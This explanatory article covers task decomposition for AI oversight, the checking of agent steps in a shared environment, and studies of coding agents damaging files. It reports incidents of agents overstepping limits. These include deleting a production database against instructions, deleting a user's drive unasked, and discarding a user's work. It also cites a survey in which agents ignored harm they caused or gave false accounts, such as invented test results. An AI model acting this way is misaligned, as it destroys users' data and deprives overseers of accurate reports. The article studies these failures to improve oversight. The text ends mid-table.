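# Shared environment state and the checking of agent subtasks in isolation

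## Context-free subtasks and what an agent's environment adds

A context-free subtask is a piece of a larger task that one person or program can do, and another can judge, from a short description, without knowing the rest of the task. Several proposals for overseeing capable AI systems rely on dividing long tasks into such pieces. The idea took shape in 2018, in research on question answering. The work of AI agents, meaning language models that run commands, edit files and use websites, is different because their actions change a repository, a server or an account, and those changes can affect later actions. An agent's environment state is the files, installed packages, running processes, databases and accounts that its actions can read or change. Whether an action was right often depends on this state, and a subtask's short description usually leaves most of it out.

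### Why divide a task at all

The case for splitting tasks into small pieces starts from the difficulty of finding a training signal, a way to evaluate how well a machine learning system did. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In Go, a program can determine who won. For image labelling or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or judge an attempt. Designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network involves too much information for any one person to do either. The transit system's actual results would provide a signal, but only after years. User-reported satisfaction is easier to measure and available immediately, but a system that optimises it hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

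A person who cannot judge a whole task may still be able to judge part of it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the same research, uses the example of defending a network. A person could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After many further splits, a subtask can be as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can name the parts of a task and can do the smallest parts themselves. The subtask about interaction is easy to overlook, but without it nobody would look for an attack that uses a server and a router together.

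### A tree of questions

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied the same kind of division with human participants and called it factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. Every copy can then have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The question is which problems this arrangement could solve and which it couldn't.

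Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, published in March 2018, works through a small case. Someone has to multiply 351 by 5019 and asks three subquestions:

```
How much is 351 times 5019?                       1761669
├── How much is 300 times 5019?                   1505700
├── How much is 50 times 5019?                    250950
└── What do 1505700, 250950 and 5019 add up to?   1761669
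```

A different person answers each question, and each may ask further subquestions. The parent passes down only the question, and the child passes back only the answer. The addition depends on the two multiplications, but the parent has copied their results into the addition question, so the person adding the numbers need not know that anybody is multiplying. A checker can confirm the addition without seeing the other questions. Ought argued that because each person works briefly and in isolation, no unobserved state can build up in anyone's head.

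Some inputs, such as a book, are too long to copy into a question. For these, Ought used pointers, which are references to stored data that a worker can open or pass along unopened. The data behind a pointer never changes. Ought's reason for this rule was that each worker's job is to return whatever most helps the person who asked, and that job becomes unclear if a change made in one place can affect distant parts of the tree without passing through the parent.

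Dividing work this way is slow. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, nearly all on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when divided. Ought was reluctant to conclude much and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". In a sister experiment, Relay, people took ten-minute turns at a single workspace. A tree of sound steps also doesn't guarantee a sound result. The taxonomy raises the possibility that every worker acts sensibly on what they see, but the whole computation fails because nobody sees enough of it to notice the problem.

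### Iterated amplification

A tree that branches at every level soon needs more people than anyone can hire. Iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, trains a model to stand in for the tree. They write *X* for the model, *H* for the human expert, and Amplify^H(*X*) for the expert working with several copies of the model. Four processes run in parallel:

1. *H* receives a question, asks a series of subquestions, gets an answer to each from an independent copy of *X*, and composes a final answer. The system records every decision *H* makes.
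2. A second model, *H′*, learns from these records to imitate the expert's choice of subquestions and final answers.
3. *H′* and copies of *X* then answer many more questions together, with no human present.
4. *X* learns to predict those final answers directly from the questions.

At first *X* answers at random, so the expert can solve only questions that need no help. *X* learns those easy answers, the expert uses them to answer slightly harder questions, *X* learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. The finished model does not have to follow the decomposition when it answers, since the tree served only to produce training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of the scheme as repeatedly training a model *M* to imitate a human who answers questions with access to *M*.

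Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path in a graph and computing repeated applications of a permutation. A hand-coded algorithm decomposed the questions in place of a human expert. Amplification learned almost as quickly as ordinary supervised learning from the true answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-coded algorithm per problem, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The paper acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. It argues that they can, mainly by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform their individual members.

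### Caching as a test

The tree relies on the right answer to a subquestion depending only on the subquestion's text, including whatever its pointers lead to. Subquestions can share material without breaking this property. In the amplification experiments, every subquestion about a graph concerned the same graph, but no answer altered it. Another of the five problems supplies a list of 64 definitions, such as *x* := 3 or *x* := *f*(*y*, *z*), and asks for the value of one variable. Each variable has exactly one definition, so "What is the value of *x*?" has the same answer whenever it is asked. If the list could assign *x* twice, as ordinary programs do, the right answer would depend on when the question was asked.

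Caching offers a practical test of the property. If the text fixes the answer, a program can store the answer and return it wherever the same text recurs. Ought built three question-answering prototypes around trees like the one above. Mosaic, a web application, had no automation (Ought, 2018). The command-line program Patchwork and its successor Affable reused stored work. Patchwork's documentation states the assumption that the human is "a pure function from contexts to actions". A context is a fixed view of one workspace, with its question, notes, subquestions and opened pointers. When an identical context recurs, Patchwork repeats the stored action without asking the human again.

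Pointers extend this reuse to many more cases, because an action chosen without opening a pointer holds for anything the pointer might lead to. Two recorded workspaces, one for an empty list and one for a non-empty list, capture the procedure for finding the length of any list. The effect was larger with Affable, whose developer, Derek Elkins, worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The cached steps were enough to automate the evaluation of every later expression. Ought could export those steps as readable code, which Elkins checked for correctness.

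A cache of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the context includes a detail that doesn't affect the answer. Patchwork's documentation describes this problem for work budgets. If each workspace displays its remaining budget, two otherwise identical questions no longer match, and a person has to answer both. This only wastes labour, and one suggested remedy was to round the displayed budgets to the nearest power of ten. The second, more serious problem is that the context omits a detail that does affect the answer. For example, an agent checks whether a project's tests pass by running the test suite, and they do. It then edits a file. The stored "yes" is no longer reliable, but the question is worded exactly as before.

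The test is whether the right answer depends on anything outside the question's text, so a question can pass even if two people answer it differently. Whether it passes also depends on the time available. Ought thought it acceptable to treat the world as fixed for lookups on Google or Wikipedia if the information changes slowly compared with how long the work takes. It treated a computer that keeps its state from one worker to the next differently, because workers with direct access to it would interfere with each other.

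The taxonomy sketches two ways around this. One gives the computer a pointer that nobody can copy and that each message uses up, so only one worker at a time can act on the computer. The other reruns the whole tree of questions after every interaction, with a transcript of everything observed so far, but recomputes only the parts that depend on new observations. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a plan for a practical system, left interaction with the world to a second stage, after question trees, pointers and caching.

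### The agent loop

An agent's work involves interacting with the world from the start. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's software agent, works. The program sends the user's request to a language model, which either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model replies to the user, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

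The model's side of this loop still resembles the question tree. Codex sends the entire conversation with every request, so the model receives all its information as text, and the server can reuse its earlier computation whenever a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one. But a command can alter the machine, and running the same command again can produce a different output. As Bolin points out, the main output of a software agent is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, not the closing message.

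A compact notation separates the two kinds of output. It comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents for an imaginary shop and airline. One step takes a state and an action to a new state and an observation:

(*s*, *a*) ↦ (*s′*, *o*)

In τ-bench, *s* is the content of the company's database, *a* is a call to one of its tools, *s′* is the content of the database after the call, and *o* is what the tool returns. The agent learns about *s* only through such calls. The state before a step, *s*, is called its pre-state, and the state after it, *s′*, is its post-state. The pre-state and the action completely determine the result on τ-bench's database, but on a real server other users and running processes can also change the state in the meantime.

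In this notation, a question in Ought's tree is a step that leaves the state unchanged (*s′* = *s*) and returns an observation that depends only on *a*. Reading a file also leaves the state unchanged, but the observation depends on *s* as well as *a*. Editing a file changes the state.

A local check judges one step using only the step itself and a small amount of stated information about its surroundings. If *d* is the description of the subtask, the check can be written as *C*(*d*, *a*, *o*, *e*), which returns "accept" or "reject". The pre-state and post-state are normally far too large to read in full, so *e* is a selection of facts about them. For a context-free question, *e* can be empty.

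Researchers use the word "state" for different things. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the state of a language-model agent is its interaction history so far. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) divides state into two components, one for the external environment and one for the exchange with the user. These can differ, since an agent may have a complete transcript and still be mistaken about the database. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) builds this gap into its tests by letting agents see what the tools return but never the raw customer records they work on.

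### What the checker is missing

A checker that knows only a subtask's description can approve an action it should reject. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. An exchange requires the order to have the status "delivered", and a return changes that status to "return requested". If an overseer splits the request into "return the bottle" and "exchange the bed and the chair" and gives each piece to a separate checker, both checkers accept, because either action is permissible on an untouched order. Whichever action comes second breaks the rule. Both descriptions also omit the customer's instruction to choose the action that saves more money if only one is possible. The return saves 54.04 and the exchange saves 41.64, so the agent should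 process only the return.

So the text of the subtask no longer fixes the right answer. The answer also now includes a change to the environment that later steps inherit. In the question tree, a wrong answer reaches the parent as a message, and the parent can doubt it or ask again. But if an agent processes a return by mistake, the order's new status stays in the database, and any later step on that order will encounter it even if no one passed on a message about it. The message may also describe the change inaccurately. Bolin's example of a closing message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". A checker who reads only that message can't tell whether the file is empty.

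Yao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by checking only the final state. They wrote each task so that only one final database is correct, ran every shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguities, and compare the agent's final database with the correct one. They concede that an agent can still pass after issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) also describes a verification function that examines the environment after the last step, and its formulation is meant to cover coding and web browsing too. Such checks need someone who already knows what the finished state should look like. Nobody knows this for the tasks that motivated decomposition, so the overseer has to judge single steps using whatever *e* contains. Proposals for what *e* should contain range from a few declared facts to the complete state.

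## How steps in a shared environment come to depend on one another

A checker needs information about other steps only if they can affect the step it is judging. Parallel computing has a simple rule for determining this, based on comparing what the steps read and write. A step's read set is the parts of the environment state that it depends on, and its write set is the parts it changes. Together, these sets are the step's footprint. Listing the files in a folder has a read set but an empty write set. Changing one line of a file puts the file in both sets, because the new version keeps the other lines from the old one.

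### Bernstein's conditions

In 1966 Bernstein published conditions under which two parts of a program can run at the same time without altering the result. Harvey Mudd College's *Compilation Considerations for Parallel and Vector Architectures*, a set of lecture slides, gives them as three equations. For two steps with read sets *R*₁ and *R*₂ and write sets *W*₁ and *W*₂, they are:

- *W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ = ∅ (the steps write to different places)
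- *W*₁ ∩ *R*₂ = ∅ (step 2 reads nothing that step 1 writes)
- *W*₂ ∩ *R*₁ = ∅ (step 1 reads nothing that step 2 writes)

Two steps are independent if neither writes what the other reads or writes, though both may read the same file. Independent steps leave the environment in the same state in either order, and each returns the same observation it would have returned without the other.

Temple University's *CIS 307*, the notes for a course on operating systems, gives the example of *x* := *u* + *v* followed by *y* := *x* × *w*. The second line depends on the first because it reads the *x* that the first line writes. Swapping them would compute *y* from an old value of *x*.

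The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two steps that both switch the same setting to "on" violate the first condition, but their order makes no difference. Temple University calls the conditions "informative but too demanding", since programs usually need to share data. Programmers therefore allow sharing and use synchronisation to prevent harmful orders.

For an agent, the harder problem is listing everything a step reads or changes (its footprint). Two steps that create different files can still depend on each other because both use disk space. If the disk has room for only one, whichever runs second will fail. A command that runs a project's tests may read every source file, the installed packages and the system clock, so its result can depend on almost any earlier edit.

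### How the number of possible interactions grows

A task with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps that might interact, which is 780 pairs for 40 steps, 3,160 for 80 and 44,850 for 300. Two steps that only read can't conflict, so if 30 of the 40 steps only read, 435 pairs can be ruled out and 345 remain.

Comparing pairs of steps takes far less work than trying every order. If two agents work in one repository and each takes 20 steps, their steps can interleave in about 138 billion ways, but only 400 pairs contain one step from each agent. If all 400 pairs meet Bernstein's conditions, every order gives the same result. Checking those conditions requires knowing each step's footprint.

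Direct conflicts between pairs also don't capture everything, because one step can affect another through steps in between. Temple University gives a program of six lines:

```
a := x + y
b := z + 1
c := a - b
w := c + 1
d := a + e
w := w * d
```

Six of the fifteen pairs violate one of the conditions. The first and last lines satisfy the conditions as a pair because they have no variable in common. But if the first line computes *a* wrongly, the error reaches the final *w* through both *c* and *d*. Confirming the multiplication in the last line therefore doesn't show that *w* is right.

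### A timeout in the wrong unit

Suppose a repository stores a timeout, the longest time a program should wait for a server to reply, as 30 seconds. A function called the loader reads this number from the settings file. The program's network library expects milliseconds. An overseer hands out two subtasks:

- **A:** "Make the loader return the timeout in milliseconds."
- **B:** "Make the download client use the timeout from the settings."

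The agent working on B starts from a copy of the repository in which the loader still returns seconds, so it multiplies by 1,000. The relevant code is as follows:

```
settings file      timeout = 30                        (seconds)

loader, before A   return settings.timeout
loader, after A    return settings.timeout * 1000

client, from B     wait_ms = load_timeout() * 1000
```

A's test sets the timeout to 30 and confirms that the loader returns 30,000. B's test replaces the loader with a stand-in that returns 30, as the old one did, and confirms that the client waits 30,000 milliseconds. Both tests pass. Once both changes are in the repository, the client converts a number that the loader has already converted:

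| Loader in place | Loader returns | Client waits up to |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 30,000 ms, or 30 seconds |
| New, from A | 30,000 | 30,000,000 ms, or 8 hours 20 minutes |

The two subtasks edit different files, so the version-control system finds no conflict when it combines them. But A's write set overlaps B's read set, because A edits the loader and B depends on what the loader returns. This dependency is easy to miss because the loader appears in B's code only as a function name.

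Running both tests again on the combined repository wouldn't reveal the problem, because B's test still uses a stand-in for the server. A test against a real server would also pass as long as the server replied promptly. The fault appears only when a server doesn't reply and the program hangs for the rest of the working day.

Both checkers judged reasonably. Multiplying by 1,000 was right for the repository that B's agent read but wrong for the combined one. If that agent had started after A finished, it could have read the new loader and left out the multiplication. If A had come second, its agent would have had to find the client and correct it, which is more work than A's description suggests. In either case, the checker also needed to know which unit the loader returns in the combined repository.

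The timeout is one example of dependence between steps. There are four main routes by which it arises:

- The effect of an action depends on the pre-state.
- A later step reads what this one left behind.
- A step breaks a condition that no subtask owns.
- Someone else, or an automatic rule, changes the state in between.

One accident can involve several of these.

### The effect depends on the pre-state

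The same command can do different things on different machines. GNU's *mv*, the manual page for a standard command that moves and renames files, lists one form whose last argument is a new name and another whose last argument is a folder. Which one applies can depend on what already exists:

| Pre-state | Effect of `mv report.txt archive` |
|---|---|
| `archive` is a folder | The file moves into the folder |
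| Nothing is called `archive` | The file's name changes to `archive` |
| `archive` is an ordinary file | `report.txt` takes its place, and the old contents are lost |

Suppose an agent tries to create the folder `archive`, fails without noticing, and then moves ten files there with ten separate commands. The first command renames its file to `archive`. Each later command replaces that file with the next one, so only the tenth file is left, though all ten commands report success.

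Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, reportedly lost a user's files in much this way. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its contents to a new folder. According to a WinBuzzer article held by the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. The moves allegedly overwrote all but one file, and attempts to undo them failed.

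How the files were lost is still in dispute. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with his analysis. That analysis blamed a single move command with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every file in the folder. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, one commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto one file name. Another said that the overwriting should have left a file with the new folder's name, but the recorded output showed no such file. Neither objection affects the account of the step before the move, in which the agent relied on a folder that didn't exist.

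A checker who saw only "move the files to the new folder" and the matching command would have had no reason to object, because neither showed whether the folder existed. An agent can't always get such facts from a command's report of success. *Obsidian CLI*, a bug report about a note-taking program, describes a command for moving notes that prints an error message but still returns the code for success when the destination folder doesn't exist. The user who reported this found it while running AI agents in an automated workflow.

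The pre-state includes the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, as well as the files. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that an agent wrote a renaming script for bash, but a different shell, zsh, ran it. Files overwrote one another, and the agent didn't compare the number of files before and after or look for duplicate names.

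A checker that doesn't know the state of the environment before a step can also reject a step that works. One commenter on frontpage describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, deleted a whole source file while trying to remove one unused function. Claude then ran an "undo" command, which the commenter considered the wrong command, but it restored the file because Claude had been told to save a version after every command and had just done so.

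### A later step reads what this one left

A web shop usually keeps a customer's basket between visits. Suppose an agent has the subtask "find out what delivery of this printer costs". It puts the printer in the basket, reads the delivery charge and reports it correctly. The next day another agent has the subtask "order two ink cartridges". It adds the cartridges and pays for everything in the basket, including the printer.

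The first subtask didn't ask for a printer in the basket, so the printer is a side effect. It did no harm at the time, and a checker comparing the reported delivery charge with the shop's page would find them equal. The second agent's final action, a click on "Pay", is the same click it would have made with only the cartridges in the basket. Catching the problem means examining the basket either after the first subtask or before the payment.

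Leftovers of this kind can be far from the files a task is about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a program containing a malicious component. The build runs the component's script, which changes the user's shell configuration, a file that the command line reads when it starts. The change can therefore affect later commands in unrelated projects. Harmless software has similar effects. A package manager, which downloads and installs libraries, may write to folders that several projects share. Upgrading a library for one project then changes the code that another project runs.

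### A condition that no subtask owns

Some requirements concern the environment as a whole. Suppose a website runs on two servers and needs at least one of them running. One subtask shuts down server 1 for maintenance, and another shuts down server 2. Either is acceptable alone, but together they take the site offline.

The two steps satisfy Bernstein's conditions, because one reads and writes only server 1 and the other only server 2. The conditions ensure that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, but the result can still be bad. Recognizing the problem requires knowing that one server must stay up. Such a requirement is an invariant, a condition that must hold before and after every step. If each agent had to confirm that the other server was running before shutting down its own, each step would read what the other writes, and the pair would violate the conditions.

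A condition can also fail temporarily while a task is under way. Temple University describes a program that transfers 100 dollars between accounts holding 1,000 and 2,000 dollars by taking the money from the first and then adding it to the second. A report that runs between these steps prints 900 and 2,000, so 100 dollars seem to have disappeared. Each action did what it should, but the total returns to 3,000 only after both steps of the transfer are complete.

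People leave many such conditions unstated because they take them for granted. Zhong and colleagues cite a report in which an agent tried to fix a missing header, a file needed to compile a program, and removed the entire toolchain, the set of programs that does the compiling. In another report, an agent installing a server that gives agents extra tools corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, losing the configurations and access tokens of all the user's other servers. People who ask for a missing file or a new server seldom add that the compiler and the existing servers must keep working.

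A checker may not see a condition even when the user has stated it. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* quotes an Ars Technica report that the coding service Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to modify code. If an overseer divides a project into subtasks, every checker needs to be given any instruction that covers the whole project, because the text of a database command doesn't include it.

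### Someone else changes the state in between

An agent often looks at something, decides what to do and then acts. By the time it acts, the thing may have changed. Temple University illustrates this with two deposits to an account that holds 1,000 dollars. One process deposits 100 dollars and the other 1,000, so the balance should end at 2,100. Each process reads the balance, adds its deposit and stores the sum:

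| Order | Action | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first process reads 1,000 and computes 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | The second process reads 1,000 and computes 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | The second process stores 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | The first process stores 1,100 | 1,100 |

The larger deposit has been overwritten, an error called a lost update. A checker following only the first process would see it correctly read 1,000, add 100 and store 1,100.

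The same thing happens when a person and an agent edit one project. A commenter on frontpage reports that Claude once tried to reset a repository to its last commit without checking that all the changes since then were its own. The reset would also have discarded any edits the user had made since that commit. Zhong and colleagues collected a report of an agent that did discard a user's uncommitted work.

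An automatic rule can also change the environment between an agent's steps. Many servers rename their log files every night, so that `log.1` becomes `log.2` and `log.2` becomes `log.3`. Suppose an agent that has to free disk space confirms at 23:59 that `log.3` has a backup. The files are renamed at midnight, and at 00:01 the agent deletes `log.3`. The deleted file was called `log.2` two minutes earlier and may have no backup, even though the agent's check was accurate and its command used the same filename.

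Comparing the agent's own 40 steps with one another would miss all these cases, because the conflicting write comes from a user, another agent or a scheduled program. The overseer may have no list of what those others do.

### A survey of 290 public reports

All of these cases are single incidents or constructed examples. Zhong and colleagues made a systematic study, which they presented at SOSP, a conference on operating systems. They collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to a filesystem. Most of the reports came from issues that users had filed on the code-hosting site GitHub:

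| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| GitHub issues | 205 |
| Social media | 31 |
| Product forums | 25 |
| Blog posts | 18 |
| National Vulnerability Database | 11 |

The 290 reports cover 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They developed their categories by analysing 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

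One of their main findings is that neither users nor agents can reliably tell from a command what it will do to the filesystem, because a program's effect depends on its arguments and environment. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever `setup.py` contains. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the command line treats that symbol as shorthand for the home folder. A separate Cursor user describes a similar accident in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. After moving a project to another drive, the agent decided, without being asked, to delete the old folder. A mistake with nested quotation marks made the command delete everything it could reach on the main drive, about 200 gigabytes.

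Many agent programs ask the user to approve a command before it runs. The user then acts as a local checker who sees the action but almost nothing about the state. Zhong and colleagues named uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, which the researchers connect to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce. As a remedy, they built YoloFS, a filesystem that shows what each command changed. Written instructions weren't a dependable substitute for this information. In 28 reports, they had dropped out of the model's context when the agent program condensed a long session.

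Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, the most common operation was writing or overwriting files (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaks of secrets (17%). In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a checker who inspected only the project would have missed it.

In 68% of the reports with a known agent reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one case it wrote "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. In another 21%, the agent recognised the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, such as inventing test results or claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. An overseer who relied on the agents' own messages would have missed most of these failures. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded their awareness, but this was often too late, since 40% of the cases with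 known recoverability involved permanent loss of some or all of the data.

These percentages come from published reports, which people write when something has gone wrong. Nobody counted the sessions that went well, so the percentages can't show how often agents damage files. They also can't show which product is safest, because a widely used program will attract more reports. As an estimate for all mistakes, the 68% may be too high, because users have little reason to report an error that the agent noticed and repaired, or too low, because damage that neither the agent nor the user discovers is unlikely to be reported.

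## What inherited and hidden state costs agents in measured tasks

A controlled comparison can show how often an agent's earlier work causes later failures, which public accident reports can't. The agent does the same task twice, once in a clean repository and once in the repository that its own earlier tasks left behind. Three research groups have made this comparison for programming tasks, and each found that agents did worse on their own code, by 6 to more than 40 percentage points. Another group tested agents on business records, where automatic rules change data that the agent never touched.

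### One task, two starting points

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three changes that the project's developers made, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in their original order. For each change, the agent receives an instruction, typically about 24 words long, and hidden tests then determine whether the agent succeeded.

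The agent does the second and third tasks of each episode twice, once starting from code with the developers' versions of the earlier changes (Developer-History) and once from code with its own versions (Agent-History). The instruction, model, limits and tests are the same in both runs. Each task begins in a new session, so only the repository carries over.

Both runs start the first task of each episode from identical code, so the difference between their results on those tasks gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The Agent-History runs scored 1.8 points higher on them. The researchers also replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the tests of earlier tasks kept passing, apart from a few that the developers had deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails during an agent's episode, the agent's code therefore caused the failure.

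Pan and colleagues compared 1,996 pairs of runs from five agent programs, each run with two models. Agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). When success also required passing every test from earlier tasks, starting from their own code lowered the rate by 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Both losses appeared in all ten combinations of program and model. The loss on the new task alone grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third.

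In one episode, an agent's error in one task carried over to the next. The agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from a piece of text. The developers' version wrapped the text so that the program could read it like a file. The agent's version split the text into lines, which dropped the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the program accept text. The agent wrapped the text and passed when it started from the developers' code, but it reused the line-splitting code and failed again when it started from its own.

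### Most of the loss comes from tests that already fail

An agent's earlier work could hinder it in two ways. The code might be broken, or it might work but be badly organised and hard to extend. To separate these explanations, Pan and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the code that the agent inherited from itself passed all the earlier tests. In the table below, success means that all tests pass, old and new:

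| Code left by the agent | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Part of the 21.9-point loss follows from the definition of success. An agent that inherits a failing test can succeed only by repairing it, but the agents could not see these tests and were not told to repair anything. Even when only the new task was scored, agents that started from failing code solved it 7.6 points less often. For agents that started from code that passed the earlier tests, the loss was 1.4 points, which is small enough to be chance. Weighted by the number of pairs, the group with failing code accounts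 for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new tasks.

An agent sometimes does part of the next task in advance, which could hide a disadvantage of starting from its own code. Pan and colleagues therefore ran the next task's tests before the agent started. They removed 10 pairs in which the tests already passed and 18 that they couldn't evaluate. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This is compatible with no difference and makes a disadvantage of more than half a point unlikely. For the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 points and the interval extends to −3.8, so a larger disadvantage remains possible.

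The researchers conclude that the harm lies mainly in failing tests rather than in code that is hard to work with. None of the six properties they examined in the agent's earlier changes, including size and complexity, reliably predicted when an agent would succeed starting from the developers' code but fail starting from its own. But there were only 36 such cases, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

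### A larger loss on related bugs

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in chains of three to five. One of its modes starts every bug from the developers' fixes to the earlier ones, so it can largely separate the difficulty of a later task from the effect of inherited code, although Pan and colleagues write that it can't.

Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs from the developers' code and 36.5% from their own. Letting the agent keep its conversation from the earlier bugs barely helped, with 36.9% fixed. The loss depends strongly on a bug's position in the chain, as the results for GPT-5.5 illustrate:

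| Position of the bug | From developers' code | From agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

From clean code, the later bugs were easier than the first. From the agent's own code, they were much harder.

With the simplest way of managing context, the seven models failed on later bugs 663 times. In 318 of these (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from the developers' code. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to the inherited code. Some are probably due to chance, since an agent may solve a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next.

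When the researchers could trace such a failure to one file, the earlier fix had usually changed too little, and these omissions outnumbered excessive edits by about nine to one. In a chain from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the developers changed five files to fix one bug, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. A checker looking for side effects would miss this kind of problem because it comes from a change the agent didn't make.

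### Dozens of files and up to 23 tasks

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *EvoClaw*) tested longer series on larger projects. The unit of work is a milestone, a group of related changes that achieve one development goal. An average milestone involves 570 lines of code in 27 files. The benchmark has 98 milestones from 7 repositories, with 9 to 23 per repository. An agent works through them in one continuous session, and a milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted those it depends on. The agent can't reopen a milestone after submitting it.

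The best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent program called OpenHands. Strong agents scored over 80% on the same milestones when Deng and colleagues ran each one separately, starting from the correct version of the repository, and used the same scoring method.

The 80% partly reflects the benchmark's design. Reviewers had a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation, looked at its failures and added missing details to the task description. After several rounds, leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. Because ordinary requests are seldom written so carefully, the figure doesn't measure how well agents handle them. The milestones are clearly solvable, though, so the low score in the continuous setting needs another explanation. Inherited code is the obvious explanation, but the agent's long session, which its program has to condense from time to time, may also contribute.

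These percentages are scores with partial credit, not shares of milestones completed. For each milestone, let *F* be the number of required tests that the agent makes pass, *N* the number it should make pass, and *B* the number of previously passing tests that it breaks. The score combines two quantities:

- recall = *F* / *N*
- precision = (*F* + 1) / (*F* + *B* + 1)

The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either quantity is low. An average milestone has about 17 tests to make pass and 6,218 that should keep passing. If an agent makes all 17 pass but breaks 170 others, fewer than 3% of the existing tests, its recall is 100%, its precision is about 10%, and its score is about 17%. The best agent completed 13.37% of milestones by the stricter measure of passing every test.

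Deng and colleagues plotted running totals of recall and precision over a series of milestones. Total recall kept rising almost in a straight line, especially for the stronger models, so agents went on implementing new features at much the same rate. Total precision levelled off for every model, as more and more of the existing functions stopped working. In scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in the continuous series.

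The researchers also tracked individual tests from their first failure in the runs of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. As the series went on, failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run each made up a growing share of the problems. An overseer checking a late milestone would therefore see many failures that that milestone's changes hadn't caused.

### Why the losses differ so much

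The three studies disagree less than their percentage points suggest:

| | SWE-Maintain | ChainSWE | SWE-Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
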